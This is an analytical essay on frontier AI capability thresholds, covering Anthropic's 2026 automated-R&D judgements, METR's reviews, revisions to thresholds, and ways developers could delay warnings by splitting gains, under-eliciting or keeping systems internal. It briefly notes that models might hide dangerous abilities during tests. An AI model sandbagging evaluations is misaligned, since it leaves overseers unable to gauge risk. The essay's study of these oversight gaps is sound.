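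Anthropic officially determined that Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold. But it also said it was in a "gray zone where clean rule-out is difficult", and thought it highly likely that models could cross the threshold in the near future.

AI R&D-4 required a level of security called ASL-3, which Opus 4.6 already had. It also required a written case identifying the main risks from models pursuing goals their developers did not intend, and explaining how the company had reduced them. Anthropic wrote such a case anyway, titled Sabotage Risk Report. It had promised to do this for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, so that its compliance would not depend on a difficult and subjective judgement. METR (2026), which had received an unredacted copy from Anthropic, published a review of the report in March.

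So Anthropic put in place the safeguards required at the threshold without declaring that the model had crossed it. This is sensible for a company's safety programme, because the company can add protections before the argument is settled. But a government that was due to be notified when the company declared a crossing would have received nothing, even though the company thought the margin was unclear and had acted accordingly.

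### METR's objections to the survey

The same survey was the main evidence in Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026, which argued that the risk of a catastrophe from automated R&D was very low. METR examined that argument in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, with access to the survey questions and other unpublished material. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found that Anthropic's evidence was not enough to show it.

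One objection was that the lowest probability staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 45%. If all 16 had put it at 40%, the result would still have been 0 of 16. If a missed warning is much worse than a false alarm, a warning can be worth giving at a probability of little more than 10%, and this survey could not show whether staff put the probability above or below that. METR suggested adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people write in any percentage.

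METR also thought the survey's framing could have pushed answers down. The title included ASL-4, the stricter level of protection at issue, and staff read in the opening line that their answers were one of the main inputs for ruling it in or out. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

The follow-up messages went only to people whose answers implied more risk. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on them, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges. But selective checking can bias a result even without pressure. If five people had misunderstood the question, some of the other 11 may also have misunderstood it and answered "unlikely" by mistake.

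One of the five never directly answered the question after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR considered it a significant problem that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not directly answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct this in the public report.

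METR treated the small sample as a minor issue. Even if the 16 had been a random sample of staff and all had immediately said no, up to 17% of staff could have held the opposite view, at the 95% confidence level. METR was more worried about whether staff can judge such things at all. Its own randomised trials of AI coding tools had made it sceptical of people's reports of how AI affects their work. It was especially sceptical when people who had spent little time with a model guessed what it could do with better tools.

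A better survey could fix all of these problems, but METR had a more basic objection to the question itself. A model that cannot replace a junior researcher may still speed up research a great deal. For example, AI systems might do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people only choose the direction. METR marked itself "uncertain" on whether the absence of full automation was enough to treat the risk as low.

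METR accepted the conclusion about Opus 4.6 because of other evidence. METR had tested the model itself, and the public had used it for months without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. That is good evidence about a released model, but much of it does not exist for a model that a company uses only internally, which is when a government most needs a warning.

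METR began the official review on 6 March and published it on 8 May, about three months after the release. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but did not use it, and it redacted nothing. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions.

Anthropic probably reached the right answer about Opus 4.6. But the survey could easily have produced the same result for a model much closer to the threshold, so it would have been a poor basis for deciding whether to warn anyone.

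### How Anthropic changed the threshold

Later in February, Anthropic rewrote its policy. It had already written in the system card that the fixed tasks no longer separated safe models from dangerous ones. It thought future assessments might need to rely more on expert judgement, as its assessments of biological risk already did.

The rewrite moved the two old thresholds in opposite directions. AI R&D-4 concerned the abilities of one entry-level researcher. The corresponding test in the July version of the new policy is whether models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, which would take far more ability. A model could advance from February's "gray zone" to well beyond a junior researcher's level without meeting the new test.

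Anthropic appears to have lowered its threshold for speed. The old AI R&D-5 threshold was roughly a thousandfold growth in effective compute within a year. A normal year at Anthropic brings a ninefold gain, so the old threshold equals about 3.1 normal years of growth in one (log 1,000 / log 9), while the new test requires two. The comparison is rough, since Anthropic may not have had a ninefold year in mind when it wrote the older figure, but it suggests that the company did not simply move its thresholds out of its models' reach.

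The card contains a smaller revision to a biology threshold. Anthropic had asked experts to write a laboratory protocol for making a difficult virus, some with a model's help. It had treated an average below 4.5 critical errors, out of a possible 18, as an important signal of growing capability. After consulting experts, it lowered the figure to 1.8, which it thought better reflected the difficulty of turning a written protocol into laboratory work. The change made the threshold harder to cross but did not alter the result, because people averaged 5.6 critical errors with Opus 4.5 and 6.6 with Opus 4.6, above both thresholds.

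Companies write thresholds before they have seen the models the thresholds will apply to, so some revision is inevitable and often an improvement. But when the same company sets the threshold and measures how close its models are to it, outsiders can't easily tell whether a revision corrects the threshold or weakens it. Anthropic could make this easier to judge by reporting its next few results under both the old and the new wording. Otherwise, a government that had built its plans around AI R&D-4 would have lost its reference point just as the company reported that it could no longer clearly rule out that a model had reached that threshold.

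### From "not yet" to "about twice"

The new policy made the pace of progress the measure to watch, and the early evidence on it was contradictory. In March 2026 Anthropic surveyed 130 employees about Mythos Preview, and their median estimate was that it multiplied their output by four. The Decoder reports that Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR had found that developers tend to overestimate such gains.

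Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers what a fourfold gain would mean. On one straightforward reading, Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI if its technical staff could instead do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. Redwood thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that useful.

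In May, Todd reached a similar view in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, arguing that researchers had become noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress much. Outsiders estimated that Mythos Preview was on the existing trend in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a public measure that combines 37 benchmarks.

Anthropic's own version of that index, built partly from internal benchmarks, did show a faster rise. How much faster depended on which model was taken as the start of the new trend. Growth was 1.86 times its earlier rate if the trend began with Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times if it began with Opus 4.6, so the same scores could support either answer to whether the rate of progress had doubled. The later start leaves little except the jump to Mythos Preview, and one large jump can't show whether later models will keep up that pace.

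In mid-August 2026, Anthropic published its second Risk Report, which covered February to July. The company kept its rating of the risk from automated R&D at "low", but ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that it was less confident in this rating than before and that its best task-based tests had saturated. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, but the company did not yet believe that AI had doubled the pace of research.

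The private version was less reassuring because Anthropic acknowledged in it that the true figure might exceed two. Brinsa reports that the company's central estimate there was just under two, although it thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR used figures from the private report to calculate that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

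The public wording matched the central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to the threshold. METR found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. A legal warning that is either sent or not sent could leave out the same information, because the government would receive no warning whether the estimate was 1.1 or 1.97 with wide uncertainty.

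An external review might have revealed this sooner. The Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request one for the August report but had not done so, as thezvi noted at the time in *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR did review the section on automated R&D, but its review was published on 5 November, 12 weeks after the report, according to METR's *Updates* page. In the meantime, according to thezvi, Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5. The actual figure could therefore be above or below the threshold.

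| Date in 2026 | Source of the judgement | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Opus 4.6 has not crossed AI R&D-4, but the margin is unclear |
| May | METR | The risk is very low, but Anthropic's evidence does not establish it |
| August, public report | Anthropic | Research is much faster, but not yet by a factor of two |
| August, private report | Anthropic | The best estimate is just below two, and more than two is plausible |
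| September | Anthropic | The speed-up is at least 1.5 |
| 5 November | METR | Capabilities are improving about twice as fast as before |
| 10 November | Anthropic | The acceleration threshold is met, on the basis of forecasts |

### What the November report measured

In early November, news came out that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year before. The finding came from an 11-week investigation by METR. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people to the work. They interviewed Anthropic's staff in about 15 sessions and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

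The finding concerns how quickly the models' measured abilities grew, not how quickly Anthropic released products or wrote code. On Anthropic's version of the capability index, the models gained about as much in the year to October 2026 as in the previous two years. This growth is directly relevant to the main condition of Anthropic's acceleration test, though METR's baseline was not necessarily the one the policy calls for.

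The result depended on how METR did the analysis, and reasonable alternative choices gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, well short of a doubling. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the apparent acceleration isn't real, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. A regulator would need to know which explanation is right before concluding that Anthropic had crossed a twofold threshold.

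METR's staff also disagreed about some of the evidence. But the evaluators don't seem to have been looking for a dramatic result. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Greenblatt, who had criticised the earlier survey, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year.

The staff's own estimates had risen much faster than METR's measure. The median respondent felt twice as productive with Opus 4.6 in February and four times as productive with Mythos Preview in March. By October, users of the best internal model reported a factor of about 12, double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. These figures come from different groups of people, and the last came from informal polls and interviews, so they can't be read as a trend. Still, the growing gap between them and METR's measure makes it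 hard to use staff surveys alone to decide when a threshold has been crossed.

The report also supports METR's objection from May. As METR understood it, AI could not yet make major advances in the central parts of training without people, but capabilities were improving about twice as fast. A threshold based only on replacing researchers could have gone uncrossed the whole time. METR saw no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would take effect within 12 months. In posts carried by ETV Bharat, it added that its view had changed during the work and that it might have missed some evidence.

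Anthropic did not dispute the main finding. Sam McCandlish replied for the company as its Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people who must approve its risk reports. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and he defended the redactions partly by saying that the details were commercially sensitive.

Anthropic's declaration followed five days later. McCandlish had already said that the company's own analysis was on its way, so METR's report may not have prompted the declaration. Anthropic also did not simply adopt METR's number. The declaration rested on forecasts, so it could still be right if METR's estimate turned out to be too high.

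### Why did companies declare other thresholds sooner?

Companies had acted on thresholds in other fields well before this. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold of significantly helping people with basic technical training to make and use biological, chemical or similar weapons. OpenAI has placed models at its "High" level for biology and for cybersecurity. In September 2026 it put GPT-6 Astra at "Critical", the top level in its framework, for cybersecurity.

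A company also cannot declare that a model has crossed a threshold if no threshold exists. Opus 4.6 saturated all of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests and showed abilities that the company had not expected until later, but Anthropic's policy had no formal threshold for cyber risk.

Automated research may have come later because models lacked the capability. This explains the decision on Opus 4.6 well. Staff described specific weaknesses, METR's own tests supported their account, and months of public use produced no evidence against it. The lack of capability also explains why nobody declared that models could replace a whole research staff, since even in October METR understood that AI could not yet do the most important parts of the work alone.

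It is a weaker explanation of what happened in the summer. By mid-July, the date METR later gave for a plausible crossing, Anthropic's best estimate was already close to two. If the company had applied the standard it used for the weapons threshold in 2025, being unable to rule out a crossing would have been enough for a declaration.

Alternatively, thresholds for automated research may be harder to declare than others, such as those for cybersecurity. If a model breaks into a well-defended test network without help, that one success can be enough to show it has the ability. But no single event can show that AI has doubled the speed of a company's research, because nobody can observe how fast the same company would have moved without AI.

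Biology falls between the two. Evaluators can't safely let volunteers build a weapon, but they can compare people who have a model's help with people who don't. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran such a trial with 20 biologists, who had up to 20 hours to design new laboratory workflows. Anthropic stated in advance what result would count as a concern, and independent experts graded the work. The group with the model scored about twice as high as the control group, but the experts judged no plan to be both highly creative and likely to succeed.

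For AI research, Anthropic relied on the survey. Some of the difficulty was therefore the company's own choice, since it had hundreds of potential subjects on staff and could have compared teams with and without the model. But such a trial would have taken researchers away from their tools for weeks, and the result might have been out of date by the time it arrived, because Anthropic had a stronger model within about two months of releasing Opus 4.6.

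Difficulty of measurement cannot be the whole explanation either, because Anthropic did not require proof before acting in 2025. The system card describes the decision to write the Sabotage Risk Report as a cautious approach like the one taken for Claude Opus 4. The practical difference was that the 2025 declaration came with new protections. A declaration in February 2026 would have changed very little inside the company, because the required security was already in place and Anthropic was writing the required safety case anyway.

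A leading company stated publicly in its system card that it could no longer clearly rule out the automation of junior researchers. But the card reported that the threshold had not been crossed, so a government official who looked only for declared crossings would have missed the warning.

The declarations of November 2026 help separate the two explanations. OpenAI's 2025 wording defined the level it declared for GPT-6.2 Astra by how much a model helped researchers, and Anthropic based its declaration on a forecast. Neither company had to show that AI could do research alone. A company could declare while full automation was still some way off if the wording allowed it to rely on usefulness or expected speed.

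The most plausible account is that models could not replace researchers at any point in this period, but that the pace of progress had doubled, or nearly doubled, some months before anyone declared it. If Anthropic's models crossed the doubling threshold in mid-July, as METR thought plausible, the declaration came almost four months later. At twice the old pace, nearly eight months' worth of progress would have happened in that time.

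## Can a developer stay under a trigger by timing or splitting its gains?

Honest uncertainty is enough to explain the timing of Anthropic's declaration. But a developer could delay a warning on purpose, possibly without breaking any rule. It could improve its models in steps too small to require new tests, or spread research ability across several models. It could also test late and with little effort, or keep its best system inside the company, where some legal duties don't apply.

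### Small steps and the choice of baseline

Developers change their models too often to run a full set of tests after every change. Policies therefore need a re-testing trigger, a rule for how much a model must improve before the developer has to test again. Suppose the trigger is a fourfold increase in effective compute. A developer fully tests one model and then builds three successors, each with three times the effective compute of the one before.

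| Model | Effective compute (tested model = 1) | If the baseline is the previous model | If the baseline is the last tested model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First successor | 3 | 3x, no test | 3x, no test |
| Second successor | 9 | 3x, no test | 9x, test required |
| Third successor | 27 | 3x, no test | 3x the second successor, no test |

If the rule compares each model with its immediate predecessor, the developer never has to test again, even though the third successor has 27 times the effective compute of the only tested model and a fifth, with steps of the same size, would have 243 times. If the rule compares each model with the last one tested, the second successor triggers a test and becomes the new baseline. The third successor has only three times the effective compute of that baseline, so it needs no test, but any model that reaches four times the baseline does.

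In Anthropic's example of a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold. At that pace, a fourfold gain takes about seven and a half months and a 27-fold gain takes 18 months. With the wrong baseline, a rule meant to require a test about every seven and a half months could let a developer go 18 months, or indefinitely, without one.

Some company policies already use baselines that stay put when a developer splits its gains into small steps. OpenAI's 2025 "High" level used 2024 as its baseline, and Anthropic's acceleration test uses the pace expected without AI. Anthropic's promise of sabotage risk reports used Opus 4.5, so even a small improvement over that model counted. But a fixed baseline helps only if someone measures the model again, and the legal rules on when to do so are looser.

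*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines those rules as they stood in January 2026. Under the EU's code of practice, a developer must reassess a model when it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its earlier safety justification has been "materially undermined". This wording seems to use the last full justification as the baseline, which is the safer choice. The code also lists new tools and more computing power at run time as changes that can matter. However, the developer decides what is material, so it could dismiss twenty small changes one at a time and never consider their combined effect.

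California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act let the developer choose the baseline. Each requires a large developer to publish how it decides when its models are "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". A developer could apparently choose the previous model as its baseline, publish that choice and comply. Kwon and Casper describe a hypothetical system that its developer assesses in January and then changes daily throughout February. By March the system may have very different capabilities, but if the developer's criteria treat each change as immaterial, the developer has nothing to disclose until the next quarterly summary.

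Legislators could largely close this gap by defining the baseline as the last fully tested model and counting every change since then, including changes to tools. They would also need to say which tests are thorough enough to reset the baseline. Otherwise, a developer could run a quick, easy test on each new model and restart the count.

### Dividing the work among models and tools

A threshold defined for a single model can miss a capable group of models. Suppose AI research consisted of ten kinds of task, and a model crossed the threshold once it could do eight of them. A developer might have one model that does four and two others that each do three of the remaining six. Together they would cover all ten, though no single model would be close to the threshold. The developer would only need software that sends each task to the right model.

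Real companies have ordinary reasons to build systems like this. Kwon and Casper note that one assessed model can become several variants for different purposes, which then develop separately. Companies can also connect models into workflows that behave in ways none of the models does alone. A policy may cover such a group only if it refers to models in the plural. Anthropic's old AI R&D-4 threshold and Google DeepMind's automation level were both based on what a model could do, while Anthropic's current substitution test is based on whether its models could replace the research staff.

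A developer can also split its gains between a model and the model's tools. A rule that counted only the computing power used for training would have missed Opus 4.6's improvement on the kernel task from a better scaffold.

The obvious remedy is to test the whole system as staff use it, with all its models, tools and computing power, but it is hard to decide where the system ends. Kwon and Casper point out that an internal AI system may call on other systems, alter code those systems depend on, and start training runs that change how later versions behave.

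Measuring results across the whole company avoids part of this problem. Threshold One from Clymer and colleagues depends on how much productivity a developer would lose if it gave up all its AI agents, so dividing the work among more agents would not lower the measured loss.

### Testing late or without much effort

A test shows what a model did under particular conditions, and the developer chooses most of those conditions. Researchers use "elicitation" to mean drawing out a model's full ability, for example by giving it better tools, more attempts or extra training on the task. A developer that hopes to rule out a capability has a reason to do less elicitation.

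On the kernel task, Opus 4.6 beat the expert level with an experimental scaffold but not with the standard one, and Anthropic reported both results. A developer that had run only the standard scaffold could have truthfully said that its model fell well short of the expert level.

Models might also hide dangerous abilities during tests, as Stelling and colleagues note. Scores could then be too low even if the developer tried hard to measure those abilities.

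Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a developer must review its risk assessments when it decides to deploy a frontier model or "use it extensively internally". Kwon and Casper found that neither act defines extensive use. It could refer to how long staff have used a model, how much work they give it, or how far they rely on the results. A few researchers might start using a model as an experiment, and within months the whole company might depend on it without anyone having decided to deploy it. A developer could therefore postpone its review for a long time by arguing that use was not yet extensive.

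A deliberately weak test is hard to tell from an honest one, because good elicitation takes a lot of work and computing power, and nobody can be certain that a model has no ability left to draw out. A regulator could instead require developers to report the number of attempts they allowed and the tools and computing power they used. The report would then show whether staff used better tools for their daily work than the evaluators used for the test.

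People inside a company could make the same comparison, but company policies seldom assign them that task. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve policies they assessed a score of zero for the involvement of internal auditors.

### Keeping the system inside the company

Some duties begin only when a developer releases a model. Kwon and Casper compared how four sets of rules treat a system that its developer never releases.

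| Rules | Do they cover internal use? | What can still escape |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Probably, if the company puts the system into service for its own use | Detailed model reports are tied to placing a model on the market |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, in part | "Extensive" use has no definition, and the state receives summaries instead of test data |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, in part, for models with a link to New York | The same two gaps as in California |
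| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US Senate bill of 2025 | In principle | The bill's ban on deployment applies only when a system leaves the developer's custody |

The Senate bill has the widest gap. It would require developers of advanced AI to give the government their code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on request. A developer that refused could not deploy its system. But the bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company, so the ban would not affect a developer that wanted the system only for its own research.

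Officials would also have to know whom to ask and what to ask for. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which regulators need information about a system to show that the law covers it, but may not be able to demand that information until they have shown that it does. California has no register of developers, but New York reduces the problem by requiring large developers to register and renew every two years. The register identifies which companies to watch, but not which systems they run internally.

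European law looks stricter as written. It exempts systems built solely for scientific research and development, but Kwon and Casper argue that this exemption should not cover using AI to speed up work on commercial models. A recital in the act's explanatory introduction also says that a general-purpose model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. That might let the regulator obtain the detailed reports, but the limits of these provisions remain untested. Until someone settles them, regulators may mainly see a high-level description of the company's safety process.

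Kwon and Casper suggest two ways to make duties apply whether or not a system is released. A law could cover any system that does important work for the company, has access to sensitive infrastructure or runs with reduced safeguards. Such a law would be well targeted, but officials would still rely on the developer to report what the system does. Or the duties could begin once the total computing power used to run a system passes a set limit. This rule would be easier to check and harder to game, but computing power may not track risk closely.

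### How companies respond to thresholds elsewhere

None of this shows that developers would use these loopholes. The best evidence on how companies behave near a legal threshold comes from merger and employment law, where researchers have data on tens of thousands of cases.

In the United States, companies must notify the antitrust authorities before a merger above a size threshold. In 2001 Congress more than tripled that threshold, to $50 million. Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, used this change to study how companies behave when they no longer have to give notice. He compared mergers in the newly exempt size range with larger ones that still required notice, before and after 2001. He also compared mergers between competitors with other mergers. The data covered more than 57,000 mergers over 18 years.

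Investigations of the newly exempt mergers fell to almost zero, while mergers between competitors rose sharply. Wollmann's *Online Appendix to “Stealth Consolidation”* (2018) puts the increase at 324 a year. The American Economic Association's *Stealth consolidation under weakened antitrust laws* (2019) reports that the threshold change consolidated more than $50 billion of US output over the next ten years.

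Wollmann attributes essentially all of the increase to reduced scrutiny. The cost of giving notice was probably not the reason, since the filing fee before 2001 was $45,000, or less than 0.1% of the price of a $50 million deal. AI developers' reasons to avoid giving notice would also depend mostly on what they expected the government to do next.

Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, accepted that the threshold had changed how companies behaved but disputed that their motives were sinister. Companies might have turned to smaller deals because they feared mistaken enforcement or because less regulation made them cheaper. The study Stapp was criticizing also sorted companies into industries far broader than the markets they compete in, and it could not show that the extra mergers did harm. Later research on US dialysis clinics partly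 answers the last point. According to Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger*, mergers that were exempt from notification almost completely escaped enforcement, and they reduced the quality of care. Requiring notice of every dialysis merger between 1996 and 2017 would have brought roughly $2 billion in benefits at a cost of $10 million.

Wollmann's main result concerns deals that companies made once they no longer had to report them. A closer parallel to small steps would be a company adjusting a deal to fall just under the threshold, which US law expressly forbids. Wollmann could not test for this at the $50 million threshold because people like round numbers, and 293 deals in his data were worth exactly that amount.

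In later years the threshold rose annually, which made it easier to tell whether companies were avoiding review or just preferred round numbers. John Kepler, Vic Naiker and Christopher Stewart studied US deals from 2001 to 2019 and summarized their findings in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021). They found unusually many deals just below the threshold, and the cluster moved with the threshold each year. They found no such cluster among hotel and real estate deals, which never require notice. This pattern is hard to explain unless some companies adjusted their deals to avoid review, even though the law forbids it.

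The deals below the threshold were also more likely to include earnouts, which are later payments that depend on how the acquired business performs. An earnout gives the buyer more discretion over the value it assigns to the deal. An AI developer has similar discretion when it estimates how much of a gain in effective compute came from better algorithms.

French employment law provides evidence that some firms limit their growth to stay below a threshold. A firm with 50 employees must set up a works council with its own budget, create a health and safety committee, and report its employment contracts in detail every month. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses tax records covering all French firms from 1995 to 2007. The number of manufacturing firms dropped sharply between 49 and 50 employees. About 12% of firms stayed at exactly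 49 employees for two years running, compared with 4% at 47 and 2% at 52. The paper estimates that the rules cost firms as much as a 2.3% tax on labour, so even a fairly modest burden can keep some firms below a threshold.

Firms near the threshold also got more work done in ways the rules did not count. Average annual hours per worker rose from around 1,650 to 1,710 just below 50 employees, and investment per worker rose near the threshold. Similarly, an AI developer might improve its tools because the rule measures only its models.

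The evidence that firms split themselves up is weaker. A French business can divide into subsidiaries with fewer than 50 employees each, but it has to file separate accounts and show that the parts operate autonomously. Garicano and colleagues found the same drop at 50 among independent firms, so splitting can't be the main explanation. The drop shrank when they counted each group's subsidiaries together, which may mean that some groups had split to avoid the rules.

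Other countries don't always show such a clear pattern. Garicano and colleagues cite studies of Italy, Portugal, Sri Lanka and India that found slower growth just below legal thresholds but relatively little effect on the overall distribution of firm sizes. They suggest that overlapping rules, uneven enforcement or poor data may be responsible.

Managers can keep a deal's price or a firm's headcount just below a numerical threshold. A developer could do the same with a threshold set at a fourfold increase in effective compute, but not with one that depends on whether AI "plausibly" caused a "substantial" part of a speed-up. With wording that vague, it could leave its models unchanged and simply judge that they were still below the threshold. Replacing vague thresholds with clear numbers would therefore stop developers from avoiding a warning through their own judgment, but make it easier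 to avoid one by adjusting their models.

Avoidance would also be harder to detect among AI developers. The French pattern is visible because the data cover about 200,000 manufacturing firms. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so no statistical cluster could appear, and a regulator would have to examine each company's decisions.

### Are AI developers doing this?

Kwon and Casper show what the rules allow but do not accuse any developer of exploiting them. Anthropic's conduct in 2026 is not a clear example either. The company published the test results that made Opus 4.6 look closest to the threshold, and it let METR examine its unreleased models. METR criticised how the August report described the pace of research, but its findings do not suggest that Anthropic arranged the work to stay below a threshold.

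If a developer avoided a trigger, outsiders would probably not find out. The developer would not have to file anything for a gain below the trigger, and a model used only inside the company has no outside users to notice what it can do.

Even full access to a company's records might not show whether it was deliberately staying under a trigger, because developers have other good reasons to do all of these things. Chan and colleagues note that a major training run can take three months or more, and that repeatedly improving the same model after training is one possible way to avoid the delay. A developer in a hurry would therefore take many small steps even if no rule existed. Specialised variants can be useful for particular jobs, evaluators may be short of time, and companies naturally try new models internally first.

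A rule that requires proof of bad faith would rarely catch anyone in these circumstances. A cumulative baseline works without such proof, because an increase to 27 times the tested model's effective compute counts the same whatever the developer intended.

Developers have some incentive to disclose their progress, because they want investors, customers and recruits to know how advanced they are. Dario Amodei said in 2025 that AI was generating about 90% of Anthropic's code, according to Kwon and Casper, and OpenAI itself announced its automated research intern. A company that advertises such progress would find it awkward to tell a government that little had changed, but it could do so without contradicting itself. Companies tend to advertise figures such as the share of code written by AI, while their thresholds depend on other quantities. Chan and colleagues found that voluntary reporting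 on the key indicators is incomplete and uneven.

Employees could also expose a developer. SB 53 requires large developers to offer staff an anonymous way to report concerns and to give monthly updates on any investigation. Its protections apply to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who noticed a run of suspiciously small steps might not be covered. The RAISE Act had no equivalent protections when Kwon and Casper reviewed it. An employee who saw only one of the steps might also not recognise the pattern.

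Legal penalties are a weaker deterrent. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million is small for a frontier developer. Kwon and Casper list stronger options, including fines that grow with a company's revenue and personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent what their internal systems can do. Both depend on someone detecting the violation.

Lawmakers can also reduce the incentive to avoid a trigger by making it lead only to a confidential notice, rather than a possible halt to the developer's research. But the threshold in US merger law also required only a notice, and companies still adjusted their deals to avoid the scrutiny that could follow. An AI developer that remembers the suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026 may likewise suspect that a notice would lead to further action.

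## Could a leaked warning speed up the rivals?

A developer may also hold back a notice because it fears that competitors will learn its contents. Officials could leak the notice to reporters, hackers could steal it, or a competitor could request it under a public-records law. Governments similarly worry that a warning meant to give one country time to prepare could lead another to spend more on its own AI research, steal the model or sabotage the project. No law yet requires a warning when an AI system reaches a certain capability, so there is no record of such a warning leaking. The evidence comes from formal models and older technology races.

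### What a leak could reveal

A notice could reveal that a capability is possible, who has it, how they achieved it and how far ahead they are. Each of these facts gives rivals a different reason to change their plans.

| What leaks | What a competing company might do | What a rival state might do |
|---|---|---|
| The capability is possible | Start or enlarge its own attempt | Fund a national programme |
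| Who has it | Recruit that developer's staff | Aim its spies or hackers at that developer |
| How they achieved it | Copy the method and skip the failed experiments | Pass the method to its own companies |
| How large the lead is | Cut corners on safety if it is close, or change plans if it is far behind | Work out how long it has left to catch up or interfere |

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rival's project would cost 10 and pay 25 if it worked. A rival that sees a 30% chance of success expects to get back 7.5, so it doesn't start. If a leak raises its estimate to 90%, it expects 22.5 and goes ahead. But a rival that already put the chance at 60% expected 15 and would have started without the leak. The break-even point is 40%, so the leak changes the decision only of rivals whose estimates were below that level.

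A leaked method would affect more of the rivals. If it cut the cost from 10 to 4, the break-even point would fall to 16%, and the rival at 30% would start without becoming more optimistic. The rival at 60% would save 6, which it could spend on going faster.

News of a large lead can also discourage rivals. Suppose whoever finishes first takes the whole prize of 25, and a rival is 90% sure that the project can work but sees only a 40% chance of finishing first if it does. The rival's expected winnings are 0.9 × 0.4 × 25 = 9, which is less than the cost, so it stays out.

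The leading AI companies are probably well above the break-even point, since they are openly trying to automate their own research. They would learn little about whether the goal was achievable from hearing that a competitor had crossed a threshold. The news could matter more to a government or a smaller company that still had doubts. Details of the method would be useful to almost everyone. Anthropic made roughly this distinction when it let METR publish the 1.9 figure but redacted much of the evidence that could help other developers.

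The developer's name would help rivals less, because there are only a few candidates. But it could help a thief decide which company to target, and a thief who steals the model weights does not need the method.

### Two models of a dangerous race

A leak could also lead rivals to take less care. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), with several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Going from full precautions to none therefore adds one point to a team's score, but guarantees a disaster if that team wins.

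How much risk a team will accept depends on its enmity towards the others, *e*. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − *e* to every other team, while a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | Maximum capability (μ) | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
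|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A team that knows only its own capability cuts safety when it is weak, so the winner has cut safety only if both teams are weak. When both capabilities are public, the leader cuts safety whenever the other team is close behind, even if both are strong. As μ grows, the chance that both teams are weak shrinks as 1/μ², while the chance that they are close shrinks only as 1/μ. Public information is therefore more dangerous in the first two rows.

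Even in this model, knowing a rival's strength does not always make the race more dangerous. In the last row, public information is safer because a team that is less bothered by losing gives up at a smaller gap, so a leader who can see the gap can be more careful.

The results also depend on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allowed for luck in a race between two states. If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety, the first state wins with probability

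1 / (1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

The number *m* is the decisiveness of the race, or how reliably a small lead brings victory. A half-point lead brings victory 62% of the time when *m* is 1 and 95% of the time when *m* is 6.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information is riskier than private information only in highly decisive races. In the example they plot, with a maximum capability of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public information becomes riskier above a decisiveness of about 6. In less decisive races, where luck matters more, two states that know they are close gain less by cutting corners, so both quickly become more careful. States that can't see each other's capability adjust more slowly.

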